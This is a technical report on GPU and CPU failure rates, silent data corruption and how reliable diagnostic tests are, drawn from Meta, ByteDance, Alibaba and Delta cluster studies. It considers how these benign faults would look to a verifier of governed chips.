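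*Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published field study of HBM. It covered more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks on about 15,000 processors in 19 data centers over 27 months, and found uncorrectable errors that required immediate action in 229 stacks. If all the processors were in service throughout and few had more than one bad stack, that is about 0.7 affected processors per 100 processor-years. The 229 stacks produced 3,334 such errors, which would be about 10 errors per 100 processor-years. This error rate is close to Delta's rate for H100s, but a verifier interested in how many chips go bad would need the rate of affected processors.

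The Delta preprint's claim that GPU memory is "over 30×" more reliable than other GPU hardware seems to conflict with the many HBM interruptions in Meta's training runs. The ratio compares 162 memory events with 5,282 errors in the GSP, NVLink and two other categories. It excludes 38,905 uncontained memory errors because nearly all of them came from one GPU. Including them would reverse the result, making memory about seven times less reliable than the other hardware.

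Repeated log entries do not explain the conflict, however, because A100 memory also looks more reliable in counts of failed jobs. In the SC25 paper, errors in the GSP, NVLink and the link to the power-management unit accounted for 114 job failures on A100s, and memory errors for five. On H100s, memory errors accounted for up to 15 job failures, and the other three for none. Both counts exclude errors in the memory management unit, which buggy user programs can trigger. Llama 3 was trained on H100s, so its many HBM interruptions agree with Delta's results for the same chip.

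The ranking can differ even between clusters with the same GPU. On RSC-2, memory faults caused more job failures than GSP, PCIe and NVLink faults combined, while on RSC-1 they caused about a third as many. Both clusters use A100s with 80 GB of memory, twice as much as Delta's. The preprint's ratio therefore describes Delta's older GPUs and their drivers, and a verifier should not assume that memory faults are rare on newer chips.

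Few errors of any kind led to a replacement on Delta. Technicians replaced four A100s in 895 days, all because they would not start, and two H100s in 146 days, both because of memory faults. That is 0.4 replacements per 100 GPU-years for A100s (95% interval 0.1 to 0.9) and 0.8 for H100s (0.1 to 3.0). In such a fleet, changed serial numbers in an inventory check would be far rarer than silences in a contact log.

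### Faults in links

NVLink detects damaged messages with a checksum and resends them, so many of its errors do no harm. On Delta's A100s, 80 jobs encountered an NVLink error and 43 of them failed, according to the SC25 paper. Of the 1,922 errors, 42% affected two or more GPUs, and clearing an error can require a GPU reset or a reboot, so a verifier could lose several chips at once from a single cause. The H100s logged no NVLink errors. Cui and colleagues checked that the links were active. They credit better hardware and drivers, but also suspect that changes in how the GPUs log such errors played a part.

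Link failures in InfiniBand, the fast network that connects servers, stopped jobs about 6 times per 100 GPU-years on both of Meta's clusters. Kokolis and colleagues trace many of these failures to a handful of servers in the summer of 2024. The clusters use InfiniBand to exchange training data and a separate Ethernet network for control traffic. A governed chip might still have been able to answer attestation requests during an InfiniBand failure, since those requests would presumably use Ethernet. Damaged InfiniBand links can also slow a job without stopping it. During the setup of RSC-1, Meta saw bandwidth losses of 50% to 75%, which it later reduced by letting switches route traffic around bad links.

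A link may fail because of a cable, a switch port or an optical transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light for fiber cables. Meta's link category does not separate these causes, and neither does ByteDance's table, which lists 1,599 InfiniBand errors, 2.9% of all incidents. Optics explained 2.6% of the repeatedly failing servers that Meta examined, apparently a single server, while optical modules accounted for about a fifth of the failures in the TeleChat2 record. These shares are too different to support a general rate for transceivers.

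### Servers that fail repeatedly

Meta's engineers call a server that keeps causing job failures but passes the usual checks a "lemon". Kokolis and colleagues found 24 lemons on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2, between 1% and 2% of the servers, by looking for repeated crashes, repair tickets and varied XID errors. After Meta began removing them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. The GPU was at fault in only 28% of the lemons, host memory in 21% and PCIe in 15%, so a working GPU could repeatedly stop responding because of a fault elsewhere in the server.

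*Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger concentration of failures in a cluster with thousands of GPUs. The paper ranks servers by failure history, and the top 5% accounted for 64% of *later* failures. On average, a server in that group failed about 34 times as often as one in the rest. Chance alone could concentrate past failures in some servers, but it would not make those same servers fail more often later, so this is good evidence that the servers' underlying failure rates differ.

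These differences would matter to a verifier who judged each server separately. Suppose 1,000 servers average one failure each per year. If they all had the same failure rate and failed independently, about four of them would fail five or more times in a year. If 5% of the servers had 64% of the failures, as in Ma and colleagues' data, about 50 would. A verifier who treated five or more failures in a year as suspicious would then flag more than ten times as many servers that no one had tampered with as the equal-rate assumption predicts.

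The fleet's total failure count becomes overdispersed when faults share a cause or when rates change over time. Unequal rates alone do not have this effect, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. Rates did change over time on Meta's RSC-1 cluster, where the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Large jobs would have produced roughly 200 failures in a typical month, so chance alone would have kept the rate between about 5.6 and 7.4. A driver bug, the InfiniBand failures of 2024 and a new health check for storage connections all caused peaks. The health check probably exposed failures that were already happening, so better monitoring can raise the recorded rate without any change in the hardware.

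*SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes failures in Titan, an older US supercomputer, using data on 19,319 GPUs. Of these, it lists 1,127 that lost contact with their host and 3,093 with double-bit memory errors. The review *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of Titan, in which the cabinet's location and the GPU's position inside it both influenced how long the GPU lasted. Heat is a likely reason, so a verifier who compared a hot row of cabinets with the fleet average could mistake a cooling problem for tampering.

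### Warning signs before a failure

Ma and colleagues argue that the timing of major GPU failures is inherently unpredictable. In their data, double-bit memory errors and GPUs disappearing from their host were largely random, with little useful signal in earlier sensor readings, so they rank servers by risk instead of trying to forecast failure dates. If they are right, a GPU that suddenly goes silent is less suspicious than it would be if chips usually gave warning before they failed.

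A smaller study, *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined seven cases in which a GPU had fallen off the bus at a computing center in Göttingen, Germany, with complete sensor data for five. Temperature, power and other readings often stayed normal until the failure, and then some or all of the GPU's data vanished. The monitoring system took readings only every ten minutes, so it could have missed a short warning. All seven cases occurred on three servers, with at least two on each.

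The rate of corrected errors in HBM is also a poor predictor of memory failure. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between it and later uncorrectable errors that required action. A genuine memory failure could therefore occur without any earlier record that made it look likely.

Some other faults do show early signs. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained separate models for four fault types on data from a ByteDance cluster. The models predicted 80% of overheating faults and 70% of power errors, a median of 23 and 36 hours ahead, respectively. They predicted 42% of row-remapping failures and 33% of excessive uncorrected memory errors, though the test data seem to have included only about six of the latter. Many warnings were false. Sun and colleagues chose fault types with plausible early signs and did not include GPUs that fall off the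 bus, so their results do not contradict those of Ma and colleagues. A lack of warning before the abrupt failures that most resemble blocked attestation is not evidence of tampering.

### Newer chips and racks

Delta's A100s and H100s ran similar workloads at similar temperatures, and the H100s had far fewer hardware and link errors but more memory errors per chip. However, the H100 record covers only the first 146 days of operation. These H100s are also part of the GH200, a module that combines the GPU with an Nvidia CPU. Cui and colleagues believe this improved their reliability, so H100s in ordinary servers may behave differently.

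New clusters also tend to have more errors at first. Delta logged a serious error about every 0.15 hours before its A100s entered regular service, and every 1.4 hours afterwards. A governed fleet of new chips could therefore start with an error rate nearly ten times its later one, and operators would be replacing parts while the verifier was still learning what was normal for the fleet.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, comes in ordinary servers and in racks that connect 72 GPUs through NVLink. Meta's research-cluster logs and Delta's include no Blackwell GPUs, and Lablup's B200 record covers only servers, so none of them gives a failure rate for such a rack. Kokolis and colleagues expect the unit of repair to change from a server to a rack with the GB200, a Blackwell system. If a single repair took all 72 chips offline, benign losses of contact would arrive in much larger groups. For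 a fleet that averages 100 lost contacts a year, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be about 85, compared with 28 for groups of eight and 10 for independent failures.

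## Searches for silently corrupting GPUs in production fleets

Training records and cluster logs include silent data corruption only when it stops a job or looks odd enough for an engineer to investigate. Finding the rest requires checking the results of computations directly. Cloud companies did this for CPUs before they published similar searches for GPUs.

### Silent corruption in CPUs

In 2021, Google and Meta each reported silent data corruption in CPUs. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls a core that causes such corruption "mercurial" and notes that manufacturing tests had missed the errors. One of Meta's machines occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, which made a database lose files. Tests can miss defects partly because they are short. According to Meta (2022), a CPU or server typically gets a few hours of tests at its vendor and, at best, a couple of days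 at the company that integrates it.

The first precise figure came from Alibaba. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of running a suite of 633 tests on more than a million CPUs over 32 months. Of every 10,000 CPUs, 3.61 silently corrupted results, and the manufacturer confirmed the faulty ones. The paper describes this rate as consistent with the looser figures from Google (a few bad cores per several thousand machines) and Meta (hundreds of bad CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines).

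Alibaba's figure is the share of CPUs that failed at any stage of testing, so it is neither a prevalence at one moment nor a yearly incidence. Tests before the CPUs entered service found 90% of the faulty ones. Regular tests in production found the rest, 0.348 per 10,000 CPUs. If all the CPUs were in service for the full 32 months, the rate in production was about 0.0013% per CPU-year. The true incidence is probably higher, because corruption that the tests had missed still affected Alibaba's services.

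The rate also varied more than a hundredfold across nine CPU designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000. The number of defective servers detected depends on the test too. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) describes a trial of ITHICA, a method that turns ordinary programs into tests, on more than 3,000 CPU servers. Its checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same programs.

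### Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices

In a 2025 post on its engineering blog, Meta wrote that silent data corruption now occurs at "about one fault per thousand devices". It contrasted this with one per million for older bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause. The figure would help estimate how often governed chips corrupt results, but the post does not define "device" or give a time period.

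Meta attributes the increase to denser silicon in accelerators, a class of chips that includes GPUs, so the figure may be for accelerators. But the post also covers CPUs, and SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, says Meta, Google and Alibaba disclosed the same rate, one in 1,000, for CPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes a figure of one in 1,000 *machines* to Meta. If each machine has eight GPUs and each bad machine has one bad GPU, that would be one GPU in 8,000.

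The missing time period matters even more, because two readings of "one device in 1,000" give annual rates that differ by a factor of about 50 to 65. The figure could mean that one device in 1,000 is faulty at any given moment. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so if every round finds every defect, the average defect lasts half that interval, and between 1.2% and 1.6% of devices must become faulty each year. If the figure instead means that one device in 1,000 becomes faulty at some point in a four-year life, only 0.025% become faulty each year.

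Meta's tests do not find every defect in one round, which would lower the first estimate. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that short tests run alongside normal work would find 70% of corruptions within 15 days. Finding the rest required taking machines out of production, which happened about once every six months.

A third way to read Meta's one-in-a-thousand figure is as one new fault per thousand devices per year. That is close to the 0.11% per GPU-year implied by the seven bad servers in Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because the job's count includes only faults that disrupted training. The one-in-a-thousand figure supports the claim that silent corruption is common enough to plan for, but it cannot be used as a yearly rate for GPUs.

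### How AEGIS checks results during training

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published a count that can be converted to a rate. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, software that checks a GPU's results while it trains a model. Repeating every computation would roughly double the work, so AEGIS first looks for suspicious results with a check that takes little computation, then confirms them with an exact one.

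One low-overhead check is a *checksum* for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training. Suppose a GPU multiplies matrices A and B to get C. The column of C's row sums should equal A times the column of B's row sums. In symbols, (AB)**1** = A(B**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. Computing A(B**1**) takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU computed 30 instead of 22, the first row of C would add up to 49, and the mismatch with 41 would reveal the error.

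On a real GPU, the two answers rarely agree exactly, because language models usually train with 16-bit numbers, which require a lot of rounding. Lei and colleagues found that this rounding could hide a genuine error. But GPUs usually add up the products at 32-bit precision before rounding the result, so AEGIS takes its row sums from those more precise values. It flags a result when the difference between the two answers exceeds a threshold, which rises after an alarm and falls after a period without alarms. A similar check covers attention, the part of a model that combines information from different words. It relies on the attention weights for each word adding up to one.

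A flag does not prove corruption, so AEGIS saves the part of the result with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recompute it. It repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. AEGIS checks only computations that give identical bits on healthy hardware, so ordinary rounding cannot cause a difference at this stage.

The other low-overhead check uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. AEGIS reduces the original and recomputed results to short *fingerprints* by XORing their bits, then compares the two. If the fingerprints differ, at least one result is wrong. This check covers more kinds of computation than the checksums, but it works only where training software already repeats a calculation.

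A verifier using deterministic replay would make essentially the same comparison on much larger pieces of work. The two versions compared by fingerprint normally come from the same GPU, so the comparison would miss a defect that produced the same wrong bits both times. A verifier who repeated the work on another chip would catch it.

### The rate of faulty GPUs

ByteDance ran AEGIS on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, or about 3,990 GPU-years. AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Fingerprints detected 12 of them, and checksums and related statistical warnings detected the other six. Only three incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a result that was no longer a valid number, while the other 15 corrupted the training without a visible failure.

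Thirteen faulty GPUs in 3,990 GPU-years is a rate of 0.33% per GPU-year, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.17% to 0.56%. Other checks, including periodic replays of whole training tasks, found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Including it would raise the rate to 0.35%.

The table compares these results with the two Meta training runs. It gives no interval for all 18 AEGIS incidents, because some GPUs caused more than one.

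| Record | What the count includes | Count | Rate per GPU-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 6 | 0.25% | 0.09–0.54% |
| Meta's later 32,000-GPU job | Servers behind interruptions from numerical errors and SDC | 7 | 0.11% | 0.04–0.22% |
| AEGIS | Incidents with a visible training failure | 3 | 0.08% | 0.02–0.22% |
| AEGIS | All incidents | 18 | 0.45% | – |
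| AEGIS | Faulty GPUs | 13 | 0.33% | 0.17–0.56% |

The Llama 3 rate of 0.25% and the AEGIS rate of 0.33% aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on interruptions and the second on faulty GPUs. The closest match to the Llama 3 count in ByteDance's data is the three visible incidents, or 0.08% per GPU-year. That is about a third of the Llama 3 rate, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few events.

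Three of the 18 incidents in ByteDance's jobs were visible, or one in six. If the same share held for the Llama 3 run, its six interruptions would imply about 36 incidents, 30 of them unnoticed. This estimate is very rough because 18 incidents is a small sample. The true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 41%, which would put the Llama 3 total between 15 and 170. Even so, counts of interruptions probably miss most of the corruption that a verifier would find by recomputing work.

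Meta's later job supports the same conclusion. Its rate of 0.11% is close to ByteDance's rate for visible incidents, but only a third of ByteDance's rate for all faulty GPUs. If the two companies' true rates of faulty GPUs were equal, chance would produce a threefold or larger gap only about 3% of the time. The gap most likely exists because AEGIS finds GPUs whose errors never stop a job, although differences in hardware and workload could also contribute.

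### Newly found faults and new faults

The 0.33% is a rate of discovery, which may be higher than the rate at which GPUs become faulty. The fleet presumably already contained some defective GPUs when ByteDance turned AEGIS on, and the early discoveries would include them. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

If both halves covered the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from 0.65 to 0.25 incidents per 100 GPU-years. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to the removals. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten even if incidents occurred independently at a constant rate. Repeated incidents on the same GPU make such a split more likely to occur by chance.

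The second-half rate is probably closer to the true incidence, but it is based on only five incidents, some of which may have come from the same GPU, and its interval runs from 0.08 to 0.58 per 100 GPU-years. A verifier who starts recomputation checks on an existing fleet could likewise find more mismatches in the first year than in later years, even if the operator's behavior doesn't change.

ByteDance ran AEGIS on training jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. If all the GPU-hours came from one pool of that size, the deployment lasted less than five months, and the 13 faulty GPUs were 0.13% of the pool. That prevalence would be close to Meta's one in a thousand, but Lei and colleagues do not report how many GPUs AEGIS covered.

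Every incident that AEGIS identified came from a GPU that later produced errors again, so these were permanent faults. Errors on the same GPU were seconds to days apart. In one case, a vendor's diagnostic tool reported a memory fault, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, it corrupted results again and the tool reported the same fault. A clean test after a reboot is not good evidence that an earlier mismatch had a cause other than a faulty GPU.

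AEGIS identified no transient corruption in 3,990 GPU-years. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.09% per GPU-year, counting only errors that its checks could have detected. If transient errors are that rare, most benign mismatches in a governed fleet would come from a small number of defective chips, so a verifier would see repeated mismatches from the same chip more often than isolated ones from many chips.

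### Reasons the rate may differ elsewhere

ByteDance puts its GPUs through strict offline stress tests before they join a training cluster. The 0.33% figure therefore covers only GPUs that had already passed, and a fleet whose operator skipped those tests would probably have more faults. The tests still miss many faults. In a later trial, vendor diagnostics caught only two of eight machines with known defects.

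Sampling also lowers the count. AEGIS ran its checksum checks on only some computations, which helped keep the slowdown to 0.86%. These checks would eventually catch a GPU that often corrupts results but might miss one that rarely does. If AEGIS checked one computation in ten and a GPU made five errors large enough to detect, the chance of missing all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Lei and colleagues do not give the actual sampling rate. Their replays of whole tasks found no further faulty GPUs, which is some reassurance, but they acknowledge that the replays could also have missed very rare errors.

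The GPUs were also all training language models, so the rate may be too high for lightly used chips, as with the interruption counts. Chips that are often idle would produce fewer mismatches in any case, because they produce fewer results.

The hardware may be the largest uncertainty. Lei and colleagues do not say which GPU models they monitored, and the rate could be very different on another chip, since rates varied a hundredfold among Alibaba's CPU designs. ByteDance's GPU rate is about 250 times the CPU rate implied by Alibaba's regular tests. Some of that gap presumably reflects a difference between GPUs and CPUs. But Alibaba tested each CPU at intervals with standard programs, while AEGIS checked the results of real work, so the gap cannot be attributed to hardware alone.

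### SDCHunter and the age of defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second ByteDance project, SDCHunter, which looks for a defective GPU after a training job crashes or behaves strangely. It returns to a saved copy of the model, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. The halves should produce identical bits, so if their results differ, SDCHunter can narrow the fault down to a group of machines. Engineers remove that group and resume training, usually within an hour. SDCHunter then compares the suspect group with a healthy one in more detail until it finds the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it.

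Exact replay works only if training is deterministic from the start. ByteDance fixes the order of calculations and communication in its production jobs, and Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per training step by less than 0.01%. If other operators can do the same, asking a governed fleet to support exact replay would slow it very little, though ByteDance had to rewrite some of its software.

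SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They do not give the size of the fleet or the length of the search, so the 40 cannot be converted to a rate. Adding the 40 to the 13 from AEGIS could count some GPUs twice, because ByteDance uses SDCHunter alongside its other detection tools.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs in detail. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 had interrupted training jobs. Some of the interruptions looked like software bugs. In one case, a GPU silently corrupted a calculation that determined the size of a block of data, and the program later crashed with a mismatched-size error, although the code at that point was correct. Some of the 54 interruptions that Meta attributed to software bugs in the Llama 3 run could have had a similar cause.

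About a quarter of the confirmed defects appeared during *burn-in*, the testing before a GPU enters service. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% around one year. (These percentages don't give whole numbers of GPUs out of 23, but they do out of 40, so they may cover all the GPUs that SDCHunter found.) At Alibaba, by contrast, tests before production found 90% of the faulty CPUs. For a GPU, then, a clean test on delivery would be much weaker evidence than for a CPU that the chip is still sound a year later.

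The shares also allow a rough estimate of how many defective GPUs burn-in removes. One defect appeared in burn-in for every three that appeared over roughly the next year. If AEGIS's rate of 0.33% per GPU-year applied to that year, burn-in would catch about 0.11% of new GPUs, or one in 900, before they entered service. This assumes that the two projects covered similar GPUs, which neither paper establishes.

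Zheng and colleagues attribute the late defects to aging. Analysis by a GPU vendor suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of circuits, and a defective GPU's error rate typically rises over time. But the ages alone do not prove that older GPUs become defective more often. Each age is recorded when a fault is first detected, and a GPU that makes very rare errors could be defective for months beforehand. The shares also depend on how many GPUs of each age were in use. If ByteDance had installed most of its GPUs at the same time and introduced better checks a year later, many old defects would have appeared to begin at one year.

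### Errors that rarely repeat and leave no trace

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defective GPU made mistakes by repeatedly replaying the work that had exposed its fault and counting the wrong results. The failure rate ranged from every replay on one GPU to 0.000001% of replays, or one in 100 million, on another.

The smallest figure must come from repeating a short calculation rather than a whole training step. Running 100 million replays would take about 28 hours at a millisecond each, but more than 30 years at ten seconds each.

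Defective GPUs fail at widely different rates, which limits what a verifier can learn by asking an operator to reproduce an error. If a GPU fails with probability p on each replay, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/p replays. A GPU that fails 1% of the time would need about 300 replays, and one that fails once in 100 million replays would need about 300 million. A few correct replays would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a defective GPU had caused the original mismatch.

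The same hardware fault can affect repeated training runs differently. In one investigation, ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same saved model on the same cluster. Six showed sudden jumps in loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, at different points in training. On another defective GPU, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss.

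Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary health data did not distinguish defective GPUs from sound ones. Clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and device status all looked normal, and the number of errors that ECC reported was unrelated to silent corruption. There was at least one exception, a badly damaged GPU that took 50 times longer than normal on one type of high-precision calculation and got every answer wrong.

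A clean ECC log does not rule out a memory fault. Lei and colleagues describe a defective GPU in which a single bit in high-bandwidth memory changed between the GPU saving a number and reading it back. ECC should have corrected the error, but it neither corrected nor reported it. Zheng and colleagues, who studied corruption at the same company, rule out memory as a source because ECC protects it.

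The health data that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects would probably have looked normal for most of these GPUs. An operator who blames a failed recomputation on a defective GPU may therefore have no sensor reading to support the claim, even if it is true.

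## Alarms and diagnostic tests: how many are false, missed or never explained

When a chip stops responding or returns a wrong result, its operator will look for a cause. If a test finds a broken part, the verifier can check that explanation. False alarms and real faults that no test confirms are harder to judge, because an operator who had tampered with the chip would also report finding nothing.

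### Warnings from monitoring software

AEGIS, the ByteDance software that confirms silent corruption by checking results bit by bit, also issues weaker warnings that it doesn't confirm. A large training job runs many copies of the same model on different GPUs. For each operation, AEGIS measures how far the checksums disagree on each copy and uses the 90th percentile across the copies as a baseline. It warns if one GPU's disagreement is far above the baseline, for example a million times higher.

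The deployment produced 21 of these warnings. Lei and colleagues traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six more came from one GPU over a month, but no offline diagnostic tool could reproduce a fault on it. Three came from different GPUs during the warm-up phase of training, when a model's numbers can be unusual enough to trigger a statistical check. Lei and colleagues do not describe the remaining warning.

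The 21 warnings occurred over 3,990 GPU-years, a rate of 0.53 per 100 GPU-years. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would produce about 53 warnings a year, about 25 of them without a confirmed hardware fault. Those 25 warnings would come from fewer than 25 chips, because the ten unconfirmed warnings observed came from at most five GPUs.

The GPU with six warnings was almost certainly defective. If 21 warnings fell at random on 10,000 GPUs, the chance that any GPU received three or more would be about 1 in 75,000. A verifier could likewise use repeated alarms to rule out chance, but not to rule out tampering, since a tampered chip might also cause repeated alarms.

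Bit-by-bit comparison can also raise false alarms. In one case, a bug in ByteDance's training software read invalid data and then wrote outside its assigned memory, which made a recomputed result differ from the original. AEGIS reported a mismatch even though the hardware was sound. The other 18 incidents were genuine, so false alarms made up about 5% of the total. But the same bug can run on every chip in a fleet, so software could cause many mismatches at once.

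Monitoring many health readings at once makes false alarms hard to avoid. Engineers on the Solar Open run searched about 300 kinds of system reading for signs of the ten failures that produced XID errors. No single reading stood out consistently, even when the same server failed twice in the same way. They searched after the failures and caution that a live system would need a separate test of its false alarms. The software took readings every 30 seconds, so checking 300 readings on each of 60 servers would mean about 52 million checks a day. Even if only one check in a million gave a false alarm, there would be about 52 a day.

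### Failures that end without a diagnosis

ByteRobust, the system that keeps ByteDance's large training jobs running, prioritizes a quick restart over an exact diagnosis. It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30 seconds. If a GPU becomes unavailable, ByteRobust removes the machine immediately. For network problems it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because links and switches often recover on their own. A verifier could also wait for a second missed reply before raising an alarm, but this would delay its detection of real disconnections.

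If these checks do not identify a faulty machine, ByteRobust stops the job and runs tests that depend on the error. After a communication error, for example, it first runs Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) to look for GPU faults. It then tests the connections between GPUs in each machine, and finally the connections between neighboring machines. If every test passes, ByteRobust treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.

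Wan and colleagues report how this worked in 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine after a live check resolved 32.5% of failures, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and the plain restart resolved the 22.7% mentioned earlier. ByteRobust restarts a job this way only after its tests find nothing, so those failures went away without anyone finding a cause. The true share of unexplained failures could be higher, because the paper does not break down about a third of the failures.

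Only 1.2% of the failures needed ByteRobust's last resort, which replays the work twice to find a machine that silently corrupts results. For example, suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. It then regroups them by the remainder after dividing their numbers by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives a wrong result. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This works only if the defect appears in both rounds. If a faulty GPU corrupts half of all replays, there is a one in four chance that it does.

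When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares which functions each machine is running. Most healthy machines show the same pattern, so it finds the machines that differ and removes the whole group they belong to. In a 9,600-GPU job, a group can contain eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. The other six or seven are healthy but are also removed and stress-tested.

This method resolved 24 of the 249 failures in two long training jobs, not counting restarts that engineers requested. If every group had eight machines with eight GPUs each, ByteRobust removed between 1,152 and 1,344 GPUs in healthy machines. The jobs lasted three months and one month on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, about 3,200 GPU-years in total, so the rate was 36 to 42 removals per 100 GPU-years. That is at least twice the rate of all unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. The removed GPUs could probably still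 sign messages, but an inspector might not find them doing the work the operator had declared.

Finding an explanation can also take hours or days. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines after a job hung while testing a model. Engineers ran stress tests in the background for several days before they found defective processor cores in two of the machines. In another case, engineers needed more than eight hours of offline tests to find the GPUs behind an error that affected only one type of data. A verifier who required a cause within an hour would have counted both cases as unexplained.

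### How often tests find a known defect

Companies can measure how well a diagnostic test works by running it on GPUs they already know are defective. Three ByteDance papers report widely different results for vendors' tests. Wan and colleagues report that EUD finds 70% of defective GPUs. In the trial by Lei and colleagues, vendor diagnostics caught two of eight defective machines, or 25%. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools caught 30%.

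Zheng and colleagues also tried other methods on the same defective GPUs. GPU-Burn runs heavy calculations in a loop, PEPPA-X searches for inputs that are likely to expose corruption, and HWSentinel looks for signs of trouble in software failures and logs. The table gives intervals only where the number of defective devices is known or can be inferred. SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs, and each percentage that Zheng and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of GPUs out of 40, so the intervals for their results are calculated on the assumption that they tested all 40.

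| Method | Source | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's EUD | Wan and colleagues | 70% | – |
| Vendor diagnostics | Lei and colleagues | 25% | 3–65% |
| Hardware tools | Zheng and colleagues | 30% | 17–47% |
| GPU-Burn | Zheng and colleagues | 20% | 9–36% |
| PEPPA-X | Zheng and colleagues | 37.5% | 23–54% |
| Training loss and gradients | Zheng and colleagues | 25% | 13–41% |
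| HWSentinel | Zheng and colleagues | 17.5% | 7–33% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 70% and 25%. If vendor diagnostics found 70% of defects, they would catch two or fewer of eight machines only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier screening, because all eight machines had passed ByteDance's stress tests before joining the cluster.

Suppose a company unknowingly buys 100 defective GPUs, and its tests find 70 before the other 30 enter service. If the tests always catch some kinds of defect and never catch others, a second round will find none of the 30, even though the first caught 70%. Screening therefore reduces the number of defective chips in the fleet but raises the share of them whose defects the operator cannot demonstrate with the same tests.

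Screening may not be the whole explanation, however, because it cannot remove defects that develop later. Zheng and colleagues attribute the many defects that appeared after burn-in to aging. If vendor tests catch 70% of new defects and none of those they missed before, the overall detection rate would fall to 25% or 30% only if about 60% of the defects found in service were old ones that had escaped screening. Either many of the late defects were present from the start, or something else lowered the rate. Regular tests in service might have removed the easily detected defects first, and the three papers may have used different diagnostic tools.

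All these percentages leave out defective GPUs that no method has found. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter, which replays the original training work, covers 100% of confirmed defective GPUs, but they used SDCHunter to help confirm them. When they deliberately altered values during training, SDCHunter detected 91% of the errors. This is a fairer test, although artificial errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

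Tests can also identify the wrong GPU. Wan and colleagues report that false alerts from EUD and network diagnostics led them to remove healthy machines, but give no rate. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools identified the right GPU in 60% of cases, presumably counting only cases where the tools found a problem. An operator who relied on a wrong identification might replace a healthy chip and leave the defective one running. A verifier would then see a new serial number followed by further mismatches.

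Because detection rates are so low, a verifier can't treat a clean report from a repair center as proof that a GPU was healthy. If an operator returned the 40 defective GPUs from ByteDance and the repair center ran only the hardware tools in the table, it would find no fault in 28 of them.

Standard tests often miss slow servers too, according to *GUARD*, a paper from MLSys 2026. Common checks such as GPU burn-in mainly test whether hardware works correctly, not whether it runs as fast as other servers. After operators began screening and monitoring servers for speed, variation in step time between training runs fell from 20% to 1%. Before then, a verifier comparing declared work with chip-hours might have found a large discrepancy on servers that had passed their usual tests.

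### Tests and repairs that change the evidence

A repair can hide a fault. The defective GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. If engineers had rebooted it before running the vendor's tool, they would have had only passing test results.

This could be a common problem for governed chips, because operators on Delta also used a reset or reboot to restore contact after GSP errors. An operator who wants evidence of a benign fault should run diagnostics before rebooting, but may be unable to if the GPU no longer responds. Lei and colleagues tried the reboot on only one GPU, so we can't tell from their result how often rebooting hides a defect.

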